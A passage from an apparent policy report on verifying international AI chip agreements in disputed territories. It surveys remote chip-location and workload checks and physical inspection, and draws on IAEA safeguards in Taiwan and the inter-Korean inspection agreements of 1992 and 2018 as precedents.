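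Although the bill is about tracking chips, it would still allow physical inspection. A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed periodic on-site audits as an option, along with location signals and certificates from American companies.

Researchers have also looked for ways to do without the manufacturer's keys. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware. In small tests they recognised chips they had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. The result is encouraging, but small tests are weak evidence that the method could tell millions of similar chips apart. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines a similar fingerprint with the distance limit, so that the check also works on rented chips that offer no signed report.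 This method gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic key and, with a cooperative host, yields only a coarse location.

The devices for checking what chips compute are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) so far offers only a schematic design for a box that records the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not cover hidden data centres, so even a perfect box would need to be combined with other methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current that chips draw, which may reveal whether an operator is training a model or running one. Someone would have to install a sensor inside the data centre to measure the current.

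### Physical access as a substitute

Scher and Thiergart (2024) state the main objection to relying on remote methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They find that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible and that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research, but that more access can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspection visits could begin almost at once, while remote location checks would first need better protection for the chips.

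Most of the methods that avoid the question of Taiwan's status are still in the laboratory, so governments that wanted to rely on them might have to wait several years for an agreement they could verify. Governments that wanted an agreement quickly would have to settle who admits the inspectors, because most of the methods that are ready soonest raise the question of status most directly.

Later work only partly updates what Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists power monitoring, trade data analysis and physical inspection among the methods that governments could use now. It still lists remote attestation good enough for governments, on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained as under research and development.

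Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about location checks than Scher and Thiergart. They think regulators could introduce them within about a year, and they rate both location checks and on-site inspections as highly effective, but only inspections as invasive. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to because they apply different standards. Avellar and Grunewald are writing about export controls, where a method is worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. An agreement between the United States and China would have to withstand that kind of cheating, so a product that works well against smugglers may not be good enough.

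One detailed treaty proposal still relies heavily on physical access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, requires continuous on-site verification of how declared groups of chips are used. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method then confirm that they stay off. In Taiwan, that could mean keeping foreign officials in an idle data centre for months.

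Physical inspection can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working copies of servers they had already sent to China. A signed reply from a chip that is switched on would help check what an inspector sees, so the two kinds of method work better together. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using location signals for continuous monitoring and sending people only to high-risk sites or when an anomaly appears. This seems the most sensible compromise for disputed territory, because it would make visits rare while recognizing that some are needed. But the parties would have to agree on the terms of a visit in advance, when nobody is under suspicion. Otherwise, the argument over Taiwan's status would start just when an inspection was needed.

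Another of their proposals doesn't require anyone to visit the data centre. A regulator picks chips at random by serial number, and the owner has a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. If the chips arrive on time, they were probably in the right country. The United States has no embassy in Taiwan, so the chips would presumably go to the American Institute, which was set up as a private body for such purposes. Beijing has no comparable office on the island. If it also wanted to examine the chips, someone would have to send them across the strait or to a third party.

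### Who certifies the hardware

Remote methods also move part of the dispute from the data centre to the people who vouch for the equipment. A government will believe a chip's signed reply only if it trusts the company that made the chip, the list of keys and the software that reads the reply.

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies that they could. The United States would have the same worry about chips designed by a Chinese company. This ordinary distrust between the two governments would exist even if nobody disputed the status of any territory.

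Taiwan raises a question of status because so much of the hardware comes from there. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into chips. They list, as a research task, developing a way to scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design. With such a method, each party could check randomly chosen chips in its own laboratory, and nobody would have to enter Taiwan.

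However, scanning would not reveal whether someone had copied the secret keys. A government worried about this would probably want to watch the manufacturer install them. If the manufacturer does that in Taiwan, inspectors would have to visit a factory there instead of data centres in Shenzhen or Arizona.

Somebody also has to issue the certificate. A certificate from a ministry in Taipei or Beijing would reopen the dispute over who may act officially for Taiwan. As a private company, TSMC could certify its own production, much as private Taiwanese associations have done for chemicals from China. But a government that suspected TSMC of hiding chips would be unlikely to accept the company's own certificate and would want an independent inspection of the factory.

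## Nuclear inspections in Taiwan after it lost its seat

International inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear industry. The IAEA took on responsibility for checking nuclear material there in 1964, when both the Agency and the United States treated the government in Taipei as the government of China. The Agency stopped treating it that way in 1971 and the United States in 1979, but the inspections continued. The OPCW, by contrast, has not been able to inspect Taiwan's chemical plants. The nuclear case shows that inspections can continue after recognition ends. It is less clear whether they could have started without recognition, because both agreements that the inspectors work under date from before Taipei lost its seat at the Agency.

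### Three agreements and a change of seat

Under an agreement of 18 July 1955, the United States supplied the Republic of China with nuclear equipment and material for peaceful uses only, and could check how Taipei used them. On 21 September 1964, the two governments and the IAEA signed an agreement, known as INFCIRC/72, that transferred these checks to the Agency. The Agency's web page for it, *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement*, calls Taipei's side "China".

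A second agreement, INFCIRC/133, covers a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from Canada. Its only parties are the IAEA and Taipei, and it lasts as long as the reactor and its listed material are under safeguards (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, 1969).

The Agency's Board of Governors approved INFCIRC/158 to replace the 1964 agreement on 23 February 1971, while Taipei still held China's seat. In a 1970 resolution, the Agency had declined to change who represented China, citing the position of the UN General Assembly. On 27 September 1971 its members elected "China" to the Board for two years, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971). Four weeks later Resolution 2758 gave Beijing the seat at the United Nations. The Agency again followed the General Assembly, adopting a resolution in Beijing's favour in December.

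Earlier that month, on 6 December, the Agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, had signed INFCIRC/158 with representatives of the United States and the Republic of China. It took effect the same day. The United States may have wanted the agreement signed before the Agency changed its position on China, although the Board had approved it nine months earlier.

Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), treats the first and third agreements as one in its *IAEA*, which says that Taiwan signed INFCIRC/158 in 1964. The date matters because the Agency signed INFCIRC/158, the agreement in force today, with Taipei six weeks after the United Nations expelled Taipei's government.

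### How the 1971 agreement works

The agreement covers the items listed for each government rather than everything nuclear in Taiwan. IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) calls each list an inventory.

When the United States ships uranium fuel to a Taiwanese reactor, the two governments jointly notify the Agency, normally within two weeks of the fuel's arrival, and state its quantity, composition, sender and recipient. Within 30 days the Agency either lists the fuel or replies that it cannot apply safeguards to it. Once the fuel is listed, Taipei must not use it to further any military purpose, and the Agency may inspect it.

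The reactor is then also listed for as long as it contains the fuel, and any plutonium the fuel produces comes under safeguards as soon as it exists. If the parties disagree about the amount of plutonium, the Agency's figure applies until they settle the disagreement. Both governments receive copies of both inventories every year, so Washington knows what is on Taipei's list.

Under Section 6, the United States suspends its right to inspect an item while that item is on Taipei's inventory. Under Section 7, an item automatically comes off the inventory if the Board finds that the Agency can no longer ensure that it is not being used for military purposes. The American right to inspect the item therefore revives, and the Agency may then give Washington what it knows about the item so that the United States can exercise its rights effectively.

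The text gave the United States these fallback rights because it was the supplier. They made it much less attractive for anyone to end the Agency's inspections. If the Board had withdrawn the inspectors because of Taipei's status, the right to inspect American-supplied material would have returned to the American government. Beijing would have faced American officials instead of a UN-linked body, and Taipei would have had to answer to its main protector. Beijing may never have reasoned this way.

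The Canadian reactor, which later became the centre of Taiwan's weapons programme, had no such protection. INFCIRC/133 gives no third government a right to step in if the Agency leaves.

Section 25 requires Taipei to apply the relevant parts of the Agency's general agreement on privileges and immunities to the inspectors and their property. Because these immunities were already in a signed agreement, nobody had to ask Taipei to grant them again after 1971.

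The text is just as blunt on most other points about status. It refers to "the Government of the Republic of China" throughout, and Taipei signs as a full party. If there is a breach, the Board calls on "the Government concerned" to remedy it. Disputes go to binding arbitration, and if a party fails to appoint an arbitrator, another party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The text has no saving clause, and the drafters had little reason to write one in February 1971. The inspections' long duration is therefore poor evidence that careful wording helps such arrangements last.

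Under Section 33, the inspection agreement lasts as long as the US–Taiwan cooperation agreement, which it defines to include any replacement. Washington and Taipei signed a new cooperation agreement on 4 April 1972, and it took effect on 22 June, according to Monthly Catalog's *Atomic energy, cooperation for civil uses*. The two governments thus renewed the basis for inspections after Taipei lost its seat, without asking the Agency to sign anything again.

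### The spring of 1972

Two secret telegrams from the Romanian embassy in Vienna describe how the Agency's Secretariat handled the change. They are one embassy's reports and may reflect the biases of the people its diplomats talked to. But Romania had joined the Board the previous September, so its diplomats were at least well placed to learn what the Secretariat was doing.

The earlier telegram, Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (1972), is dated 15 March, just after the Agency circulated the text of INFCIRC/158, which it had signed three months before. According to the embassy, the Secretariat published the text under American pressure, but waited until after a Board meeting on 29 February to keep the members from discussing inspections in Taiwan and making a decision on them.

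The Agency's lawyers argued that agreements signed before the December resolution remained valid until the Board decided otherwise, and that the resolution did not rule out inspections. If no member protested after publication, the Secretariat would conclude that none objected to the agreements, and the inspectors could go. Beijing tries to prevent the same inference from silence when it protests against other governments' dealings with Taipei.

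The embassy thought that Eklund generally favoured breaking off ties with Taipei's representatives, and that he might wait for reactions strong enough to make the Board debate the issue and instruct him.

By mid-April the Secretariat was preparing to send an American inspector, Lewis Solem, in May or June, according to a second telegram with the same title (Aninoiu, 1972). The visit was connected with a delivery of fissile material from Canada and would fit into the normal inspection schedule for the region. The Secretariat gave both legal and political reasons. It said that nobody had released it from its duty to apply safeguards. It also said that Taiwan had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and that stopping the inspections would endanger security in the Far East.

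Aninoiu also lists people who wanted the inspections to continue, including the American deputy director general, John Hall; the chief inspector, Rudolf Rometsch; and the Japanese head of the legal department, who said that abandoning the inspections would endanger Japan's security. The United States and Canada also pressed for them to continue. The legal argument was reasonable, but it also suited the governments with the most to fear from a Taiwanese bomb.

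The Secretariat was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details. Eklund wanted to go to Beijing himself to discuss both the inspections and China's participation in the Agency. Under this approach, Beijing would only have to refrain from stopping a visit, and would not have to sign anything, invite anyone or give approval.

It is unclear whether Solem went on time or what Beijing replied. That September, Beijing declared in a note to the United Nations that Taipei had had no right to represent China since 1 October 1949, and that every multilateral treaty it had signed in China's name since then was illegal and void. Read broadly, this covers a three-party agreement signed in December 1971. But the inspections continued, so Beijing either did not press the point or pressed it without success. A blanket denial like this lets a claimant state tolerate individual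 visits afterwards without appearing to have accepted the host's authority.

### What the inspectors found

Inspectors had much to look for in Taiwan. In November 1972 American intelligence judged that Taipei's "present intention is to develop the capability to fabricate and test a nuclear device", according to a collection of declassified documents, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). The Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year and was the same model as the one that supplied the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974.

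The plutonium in spent fuel cannot be used in a bomb until it is chemically separated, a process called reprocessing. Taiwan therefore tried repeatedly to obtain reprocessing technology. According to a research article summarised by the Taipei Times, the work dates back to 1969, and Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974. In 1973 the United States learned that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies. It sent its own team, and Taiwan's foreign minister told the team that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea.

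In the summer of 1976, the Americans heard of new negotiations in Europe. That same summer Rometsch, who was inspecting a reactor in Taiwan for the IAEA, found evidence that raised suspicions of secret reprocessing work at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER). He told a *Washington Post* reporter that a pilot plant there could eventually reprocess fuel. After an American protest, Taipei promised in September not to engage in "any activities relating to reprocessing".

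A few months later, the IAEA made its most important find, an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond that was not under safeguards. Someone who was probably an Agency inspector told an American arms-control official in Tokyo about it. Workers could have removed spent fuel through the port without the Agency's knowledge, but nobody found that they had. Agency inspectors blamed Taipei's lack of cooperation rather than a fault in the safeguards. An American team that visited INER in January 1977 concluded that much of the institute's work had more to do with explosives than with power generation.

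These discoveries show that inspections under a disputed authority can be more than a formality, but they also show the limits of relying on an inventory. Under INFCIRC/158, a facility is listed only while it holds listed material, and INFCIRC/133 has a similar rule. Taiwan could therefore build a reprocessing plant outside safeguards as long as it kept listed material out. The NPT is supposed to close this gap by requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Taipei had ratified the treaty in 1970, but after losing its seat it was poorly placed to conclude such an agreement.

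Taipei made its commitment to keep abiding by the NPT separately from INFCIRC/158. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that the commitment is in INFCIRC/158, but the text contains no such promise. An official American paper on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's website says that the "authorities on Taiwan" have stated that they will keep to the treaty's obligations, and that the United States regards them as bound by it.

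Non-recognition did not end the inspections, but it probably kept them in an older and weaker form. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of a book on the subject, describes the Agency as struggling with a weak safeguards agreement in a country not technically regarded as a state, but still detecting suspicious work at several key points.

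### What American pressure added

The United States made up for many of these weaknesses. In March 1977 it told Premier Chiang Ching-kuo to suspend operation of the reactor, transfer all plutonium to the United States and stop any work that could produce weapons material. It also wanted all present and future nuclear facilities in Taiwan to come under the US–Taiwan cooperation agreement. That would extend American rights to the Canadian reactor, over which INFCIRC/133 had given the United States none.

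Chiang gave in by April. INER told most of its staff that the reactor had shut down for routine maintenance. Burr's documents also show that Washington was careful about appearances. Chiang had offered to house American scientists in Taiwan permanently at his own expense, but the ambassador thought this might imply dissatisfaction with the IAEA's inspectors and suggested periodic visits instead.

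In 1978 one of these visits revealed signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme at a military research institute. Washington protested again, and Chiang, by then president, complained that it treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But he promised that his government did not intend to develop nuclear weapons.

In May 1979, within five months of withdrawing recognition from Taiwan, the United States sent another nuclear team to its laboratories. The team found INER's staff "highly cooperative", and the American Institute in Taiwan reported on the visit in place of the embassy. This is a clearer example of inspection without recognition than the Agency's, because the United States had to choose to send each team.

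The inventory also remained open to new suppliers. West German companies wanted to work on Taiwanese reactors in 1980, and the IAEA told Bonn that the inventory could include their exports. The United States required that Washington and Taipei both approve each addition, that Taiwan's promises to the United States apply to it, and that the three governments consider "fallback safeguards" in case the IAEA's checks failed. Pacific Forum's *Taiwan's spent nuclear fuel* describes this as an instruction from Washington, although Bonn had raised the matter first. A country with no diplomatic relations with Taipei could therefore trade with it using a 1971 agreement.

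None of this ended the weapons work. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to be able to produce weapons within three to six months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Taiwan was also building a secret plant to separate plutonium. Hau later said that Taiwanese researchers had simulated nuclear explosions on computers but never tested a weapon, the Taipei Times reported.

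Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, brought the programme down as a CIA informant. He defected to the United States in January 1988, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials then visited INER and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and close the reactor that year. Taiwan disabled the separation plant by filling it with concrete, using fifty lorries and most of the island's concrete output for the day.

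The Agency's inspectors seem to have played little part in this last discovery. The institute is probably right that American leverage was decisive, since Taiwan depended on the United States for its security, much of its trade, and the enriched uranium for its power stations. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, adds that secrecy helped, because an authoritarian government could give way without explaining itself to the public. Even so, the United States had to confront Taiwan in three successive years and again a decade later. An earlier statement by the Institute for Science and International Security, *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, argues that the restrictions from the 1970s were essential in the 1980s. Those restrictions may have slowed the work, but they clearly did not prevent it.

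### Inspections today

The IAEA still inspects Taiwan under INFCIRC/133 and INFCIRC/158. In a description updated in December 2025, Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the NSC, lists routine inspections, unannounced inspections and "transparency visits". Since 1995 the regulator has kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's representative office in Austria to deal with the IAEA as a delegate would, though without a delegate's status.

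In 1998 Taiwan accepted the measures in the Agency's model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where a government has declared no nuclear material. This closed much of the gap left by the inventories. States normally sign such a protocol as a formal agreement, but Taiwan's regulator and the Agency exchanged letters instead, much as Taiwan does with governments that board its fishing vessels. NSC points out that Taiwan accepted the measures earlier than most of the Agency's members.

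StrategyPage's *China* (2004) reports that Agency tests, which the added access may have helped, found evidence of weapons-related work from the 1980s, and that Taiwan agreed to extra controls. The United States had shut the programme down in 1988, although StrategyPage presents the finding as a revelation. In 2014 INER's director said that the spent fuel rods still stored at the institute had passed IAEA inspections, and its chief secretary said that the rest had gone to the United States (Taipei Times, 2014).

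Taiwan will have nuclear material to inspect for a long time. In April 2026 it was debating whether to restart reactors and had no permanent disposal site for its nuclear waste, according to WISE International (2026), which campaigns against nuclear power. Spent fuel was still in cooling pools at the power stations.

The Agency has kept the original wording of its old documents despite its new position on China. Its page for *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* keeps "Republic of China" in the title but files the document under "China". Readers on either side of the strait can object to one of these names, but the inspections do not depend on settling that dispute.

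Half a century of inspections has done little for Taiwan's standing, and Taiwan is still not a member of the Agency. An opinion piece in Defense One (2020) cited Taiwan's good non-proliferation record as a reason to admit it. Inspections can therefore supply arguments for recognition, but nobody at the Agency seems to have acted on them. If small official acts added up to statehood, decades of visits under an agreement that calls Taipei a government should have had some effect by now.

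### Why the inspections lasted

The prior agreements mattered most in 1972. Because of them, the Secretariat could say that it had a duty to inspect and that only the Board could release it, so anyone who wanted to end the inspections had to win a Board decision. Without them, Taipei's supporters would have needed the Board to approve an agreement with a government that the Agency had just stopped recognising, and they would very probably have lost. An AI inspectorate for Taiwan would have no prior agreement to rely on.

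American pressure pushed the Secretariat to publish the agreement. It also made Taipei, which controlled the sites and depended on American protection, accept checks that went well beyond the text. There is no sign that the United States had to force Beijing to tolerate the inspections, and it would have had far less leverage there.

Beijing's reasons for tolerating the inspections are harder to establish. In the early years, it may have tolerated them partly because it was not yet taking part in the IAEA. In 1972 it was still discussing whether to do so, which left it badly placed to obstruct the inspections from inside. Its first safeguards agreement with the Agency took effect only in September 1989, according to the IAEA. By contrast, it already belonged to the OPCW when Taiwan sought a substitute for membership there in 2001.

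By 1998 that explanation no longer works, because Beijing had its own agreement with the Agency and could have made the exchange of letters difficult. FAS, a group of American scientists, notes that Taiwan's participation in the stronger safeguards was linked to the dispute over sovereignty. The measures went ahead anyway, most likely because Beijing benefited from them. It was the obvious target of a Taiwanese bomb, and international inspectors were checking that Taiwan did not build one. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that China and the United States exchanged limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities at meetings called "Opera Organizations".

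Beijing could also tolerate the inspections easily because it never had to sign a document with Taipei or invite anyone to the island. The 1998 letters extended an existing arrangement in a way that Beijing could overlook. Beijing would find it harder to overlook an agreement to which it was a party, under which it had to declare its own chips and had a right to read the inspectors' reports.

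## Mutual inspection between the two Koreas

Unlike Beijing and Taipei, North and South Korea have signed two inspection agreements with each other, although each government had long claimed to represent the whole peninsula. The 1992 agreement led to thirteen meetings but no inspections. Under the 2018 agreement, soldiers from each side crossed the armistice line to examine the other's demolished guard posts.

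### Relations that are not between states

Both inspection agreements followed the formula on status in the Basic Agreement, which the two prime ministers had signed on 13 December 1991. Its preamble describes relations between the two sides as "not being a relationship between states" but a special interim relationship on the way to reunification. The text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database as *Agreement on Reconciliation, Non-Aggression, and Exchanges and Cooperation* (1991), calls the parties "the South" and "the North". Trade between them counts as domestic commerce, and they exchange liaison offices instead of embassies. The dividing line is that of the 1953 armistice, and each side keeps the areas already under its jurisdiction.

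In the Basic Agreement, both governments state the same position on status. This goes further than a saving clause, which would have left each government's own position unchanged. They could still use their full titles elsewhere. The prime ministers signed for the Republic of Korea and the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, and the following March two ambassadors used the same names when they jointly sent the text to the Conference on Disarmament.

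Beijing and Taipei would find the formula hard to copy. Both Korean governments officially wanted reunification, and each could deny that the other was a separate state without accepting a lower status for itself. Beijing would welcome a denial that Taiwan is a separate state but object to dealing with Taipei as an equal. President Lai's government would refuse to describe Taiwan's present status as a stage on the way to unification.

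### Which sites, and who could refuse

The inspection rule came in a separate agreement, the Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula. Negotiators settled the text on 31 December 1991. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*, the two sides signed it on 20 January 1992, and it took effect on 19 February, the same day as the Basic Agreement. Both Koreas promised not to make, possess or use nuclear weapons, and not to have plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel.

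Article 4 of the declaration, in the text published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, provides for inspections of subjects "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". The host can therefore refuse any subject the inspecting side chooses. The declaration left the procedures to a Joint Nuclear Control Commission, which first met on 19 March 1992. The two sides had agreed to try to finish the rules in about two months and then begin inspections within 20 days. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Two Koreas Launch Joint Nuclear Committee* pointed out that their agreement set no strict schedule and named no sites in the North.

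Seoul asked for 56 inspections a year on each side. Regular inspections would occur every quarter at places both sides had approved. Either side could also demand up to twelve challenge inspections a year at places of its choosing, with 24 hours' notice, and the host could not refuse. In *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (about 1994), Cheon, a researcher at a Seoul institute on unification, counts 20 military bases among the 56 places. NTI also gives a total of 56, but divides it into 16 inspections of nuclear sites and 40 of military bases.

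Pyongyang offered only its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and in return wanted to inspect every American base in the South at the same time. It had some reason to ask, because the United States had kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, and the South's president, Roh Tae-woo, did not announce that they were all gone until 18 December 1991. Pyongyang replied that it could not rely on the word of a government that did not control the weapons. Seoul pointed out that the IAEA had been inspecting South Korean nuclear plants since 1975, and wanted to trade nuclear sites for nuclear sites and bases for bases. In June 1992 it said the North could visit American bases if the North opened its own, but the offer produced no agreement.

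Pyongyang also objected that challenge inspections without a right of refusal violated Article 4. The wording supported this objection, because the article required both sides to agree on the sites to be inspected. The Americans seem to have understood the deal differently. Morse, a writer for the US Information Agency, reported in spring 1992 that it included a right to conduct challenge inspections of suspect nuclear facilities and military bases. Cheon, who considered inspections essential, later advised Seoul to give up the no-refusal rule and Pyongyang to give up its demand to inspect all the American bases.

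In September the talks turned to Team Spirit, the annual military exercise of the United States and South Korea. Seoul had cancelled it for 1992 but decided to resume it because the talks on inspections were making no progress. It then offered to cancel the exercise again if the North accepted rules by the end of November and a first inspection by 20 December. Pyongyang wanted the cancellation first. The commission met for the last time on 25 January 1993. When North Korea announced on 12 March that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, neither side had inspected anything under the declaration.

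### Why the 1992 agreement failed

The status dispute does explain some of the difficulty. A 1998 handbook from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes delays in carrying out the two agreements partly to competing visions of reunification. At the commission's first meeting, the North also said its agreements with the South were only statements of intent and not binding. The prime ministers of both sides had signed them, so official signatures do not prevent a state from making this argument.

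The commission argued almost entirely about the terms of access: which sites to open, how many, how much notice to give, and what right each side had to refuse. Pyongyang was prepared, at least on paper, to let South Korean inspectors into Yongbyon in exchange for access to every American base in South Korea. Neither government rejected inspectors on the grounds that the other had sent them.

North Korea's dealings with the IAEA also suggest that it objected to the kind of access Seoul wanted, regardless of who was inspecting. It signed a safeguards agreement with the Agency on 30 January 1992 and, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, cooperated closely with it for the first nine months of that year. Pyongyang did not deny the Agency's right to inspect, but the Agency was visiting declared nuclear sites, while Seoul also wanted to inspect military bases at a day's notice.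 When the Agency requested the same kind of access through special inspections, Pyongyang refused.

The terms of access were therefore the main cause of the failure. Cheon blames the absence of trust, the North's resistance to openness and the two Koreas' limited ability to watch each other from outside, none of which concerns recognition. Without satellites of their own, they had to begin with on-site inspection, which Washington and Moscow had accepted only after years of hotlines, notifications and exchanges of data. Pyongyang may also never have meant to admit anyone. Officials in Seoul feared in 1992 that it was stalling while it finished a weapon or hid facilities, in which case better terms would not have helped.

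### Soldiers across the line

The Koreas tried again with an easier subject. On 19 September 2018, at a summit in Pyongyang, they signed a military agreement that covered, among other things, the guard posts in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip four kilometres wide along the armistice line. The South Korean defence ministry's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) reproduces the plan. The two sides would remove the weapons, withdraw the soldiers, destroy the buildings and then check each other's work. They would eventually do this at every post, but began with eleven on each side that stood within a kilometre of one another.

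Each side destroyed ten of its eleven posts in the trial and kept the other, disarmed, as a historical monument. According to Inquirer News' *In a first for 2 Koreas, inspectors verify removal* (2018), the North had about 160 posts in the DMZ and the South about 60, so the trial covered roughly 7% of the North's posts and 18% of the South's. paNOW's *Korean border troops verify removal of each other's posts* called the inspections mostly symbolic for this reason.

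The inspections took place on 12 December 2018. According to the defence ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018), it was the first time since the division of Korea that soldiers from both sides had crossed the line for a joint verification. Each side sent eleven teams of seven, according to CGTN's *ROK, DPRK verify guard posts pullout across border* (2018). At about nine in the morning, the South Koreans met their hosts at yellow flags and followed them along paths that soldiers had opened between the posts. The North Koreans made the return visit from two until five in the afternoon. Both sides took photographs and video, and the South Koreans brought a device resembling a stethoscope to listen for tunnels.

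Many of the difficulties of admitting inspectors to Taiwan did not arise in Korea. The soldiers walked between guard posts inside a military zone and never reached an ordinary border crossing, so neither side had to issue a visa or entry stamp bearing a country's name. Both sides also made identical visits, so neither government looked singled out for inspection.

### The rooms underground

Five days later South Korea's military announced that the North's posts were out of action. It said the 77 inspectors had confirmed that weapons and soldiers had been removed and that facilities above and below ground had been destroyed. President Moon Jae-in's spokesman said the North had been very cooperative about the listening device.

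When the North began rebuilding the posts in November 2023, South Koreans started to doubt that it had fully destroyed them. Defence minister Shin Won-shik suggested in January 2024 that the North had destroyed only what was visible, according to The Korea Times' *Moon government accused of lax oversight of NK guard post demolition* (2024). Soldiers who had taken part in the inspections told a conservative newspaper that the South's military had relied on what they could see and what the North Koreans told them.

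A ministry report declassified that October confirmed the main point. The Korea Times' *Military fails to verify underground facilities in 2018 demolition* (2024) says the inspectors found the ten posts mostly destroyed, but the North Koreans usually denied that anything was underground and kept them from checking properly. One inspector gave more detail to Yu Yong-weon, a lawmaker whose party had since moved from opposition to government. The Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of Mutual Verification on GP Withdrawal by Moon Government Was Fabricated* (2024) reports that the North Koreans said suspicious structures were springs or water tanks, and blocked some areas with minefield signs they had put up without notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reported "inadequate verification" before the government announced success.

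Yu belonged to a party opposed to Moon's and had a political interest in the story. State auditors asked prosecutors to investigate six former officials, including two defence ministers, for abuse of authority and falsifying documents. In July 2025 the prosecutors decided not to indict any of them (Choi, 2025, *Prosecutors Clear Jeong Kyeong-doo and Seo Wook, Former Ministers*). That decision did not establish whether the inspection was thorough. The ministry's own report makes it fairly clear that the inspectors could confirm the demolition above ground but could confirm very little below it.

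### From interim relationship to two hostile states

The arrangement broke down over North Korea's launch of a military spy satellite in November 2023, which was unrelated to the guard posts. Seoul responded by suspending part of the 2018 agreement. The North renounced all of it on 23 November and soon sent armed soldiers to repair its posts. Seoul suspended the rest in June 2024.

At the end of 2023 Kim Jong-un also gave up the goal of reunification and declared that the Koreas were two hostile states. *Peace First* (Choi 2026) describes the South's policy in response as a two-state answer to a changed peninsula. In one respect, Pyongyang's new position is closer to recognition than the Basic Agreement was, since it treats the South as a separate state. But this has not made inspection easier. The soldiers crossed in 2018 under a formula that denied that the line was a border between states,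 and there is no sign of another visit since Pyongyang began to treat it as one. Worsening relations probably explain both the new position and the lack of visits. Even so, the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognition has to come before inspection.

Seoul has been trying to revive the 2018 agreement. President Lee Jae-myung promised in August 2025 to restore it in stages, and in February 2026 his government said it would seek to bring back the no-fly zone along the line. *South to seek to reinstate 2018 inter-Korean military pact* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that Pyongyang had complained that drones flown by South Korean civilians violated its sovereignty, and that Seoul expressed regret. *Defense Ministry assures no gap in military readiness* (Jeong, 2026) explains that critics worried that a zone only the South complied with would ground the drones its troops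 use to watch the North. AI agreements could create a similar conflict if a rule meant to build confidence also restricted a party's own means of checking compliance.

The Basic Agreement used the armistice line so that nobody would have to draw a border, but the location of that line is now in dispute. In October 2026 South Korea proposed military talks about where it runs, after several dangerous incidents, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. A retired general who had negotiated with the North said in November that the two sides no longer have an agreed demarcation line inside the DMZ (Park (2026), in *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*). Both sides would have to agree on where the line is before inspectors could cross it today.

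### Permission to bring a train

Two governments can agree on an inspection and still need permission from others to bring the equipment. In 2018 the Koreas planned a joint survey of North Korean railways, aiming to connect them to the South's. South Korea wanted to send a train, fuel and other supplies. *NK sanctions set to be exempted for railway inspection* (Kim, 2018) reports that the UN Command, which oversees the southern half of the DMZ, had not approved the trip, apparently because United Nations sanctions restricted petroleum deliveries to the North.

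DW's *UN gives Koreas go-ahead for rail survey* (2018) reports that Seoul at first thought a survey needed no exemption from the sanctions, but Washington was wary. On 23 November the Security Council's sanctions committee granted an exemption by consensus. It covered the survey but not construction. VOA reported that Seoul still had to make arrangements with the UN Command and wait for Pyongyang to answer its proposal.

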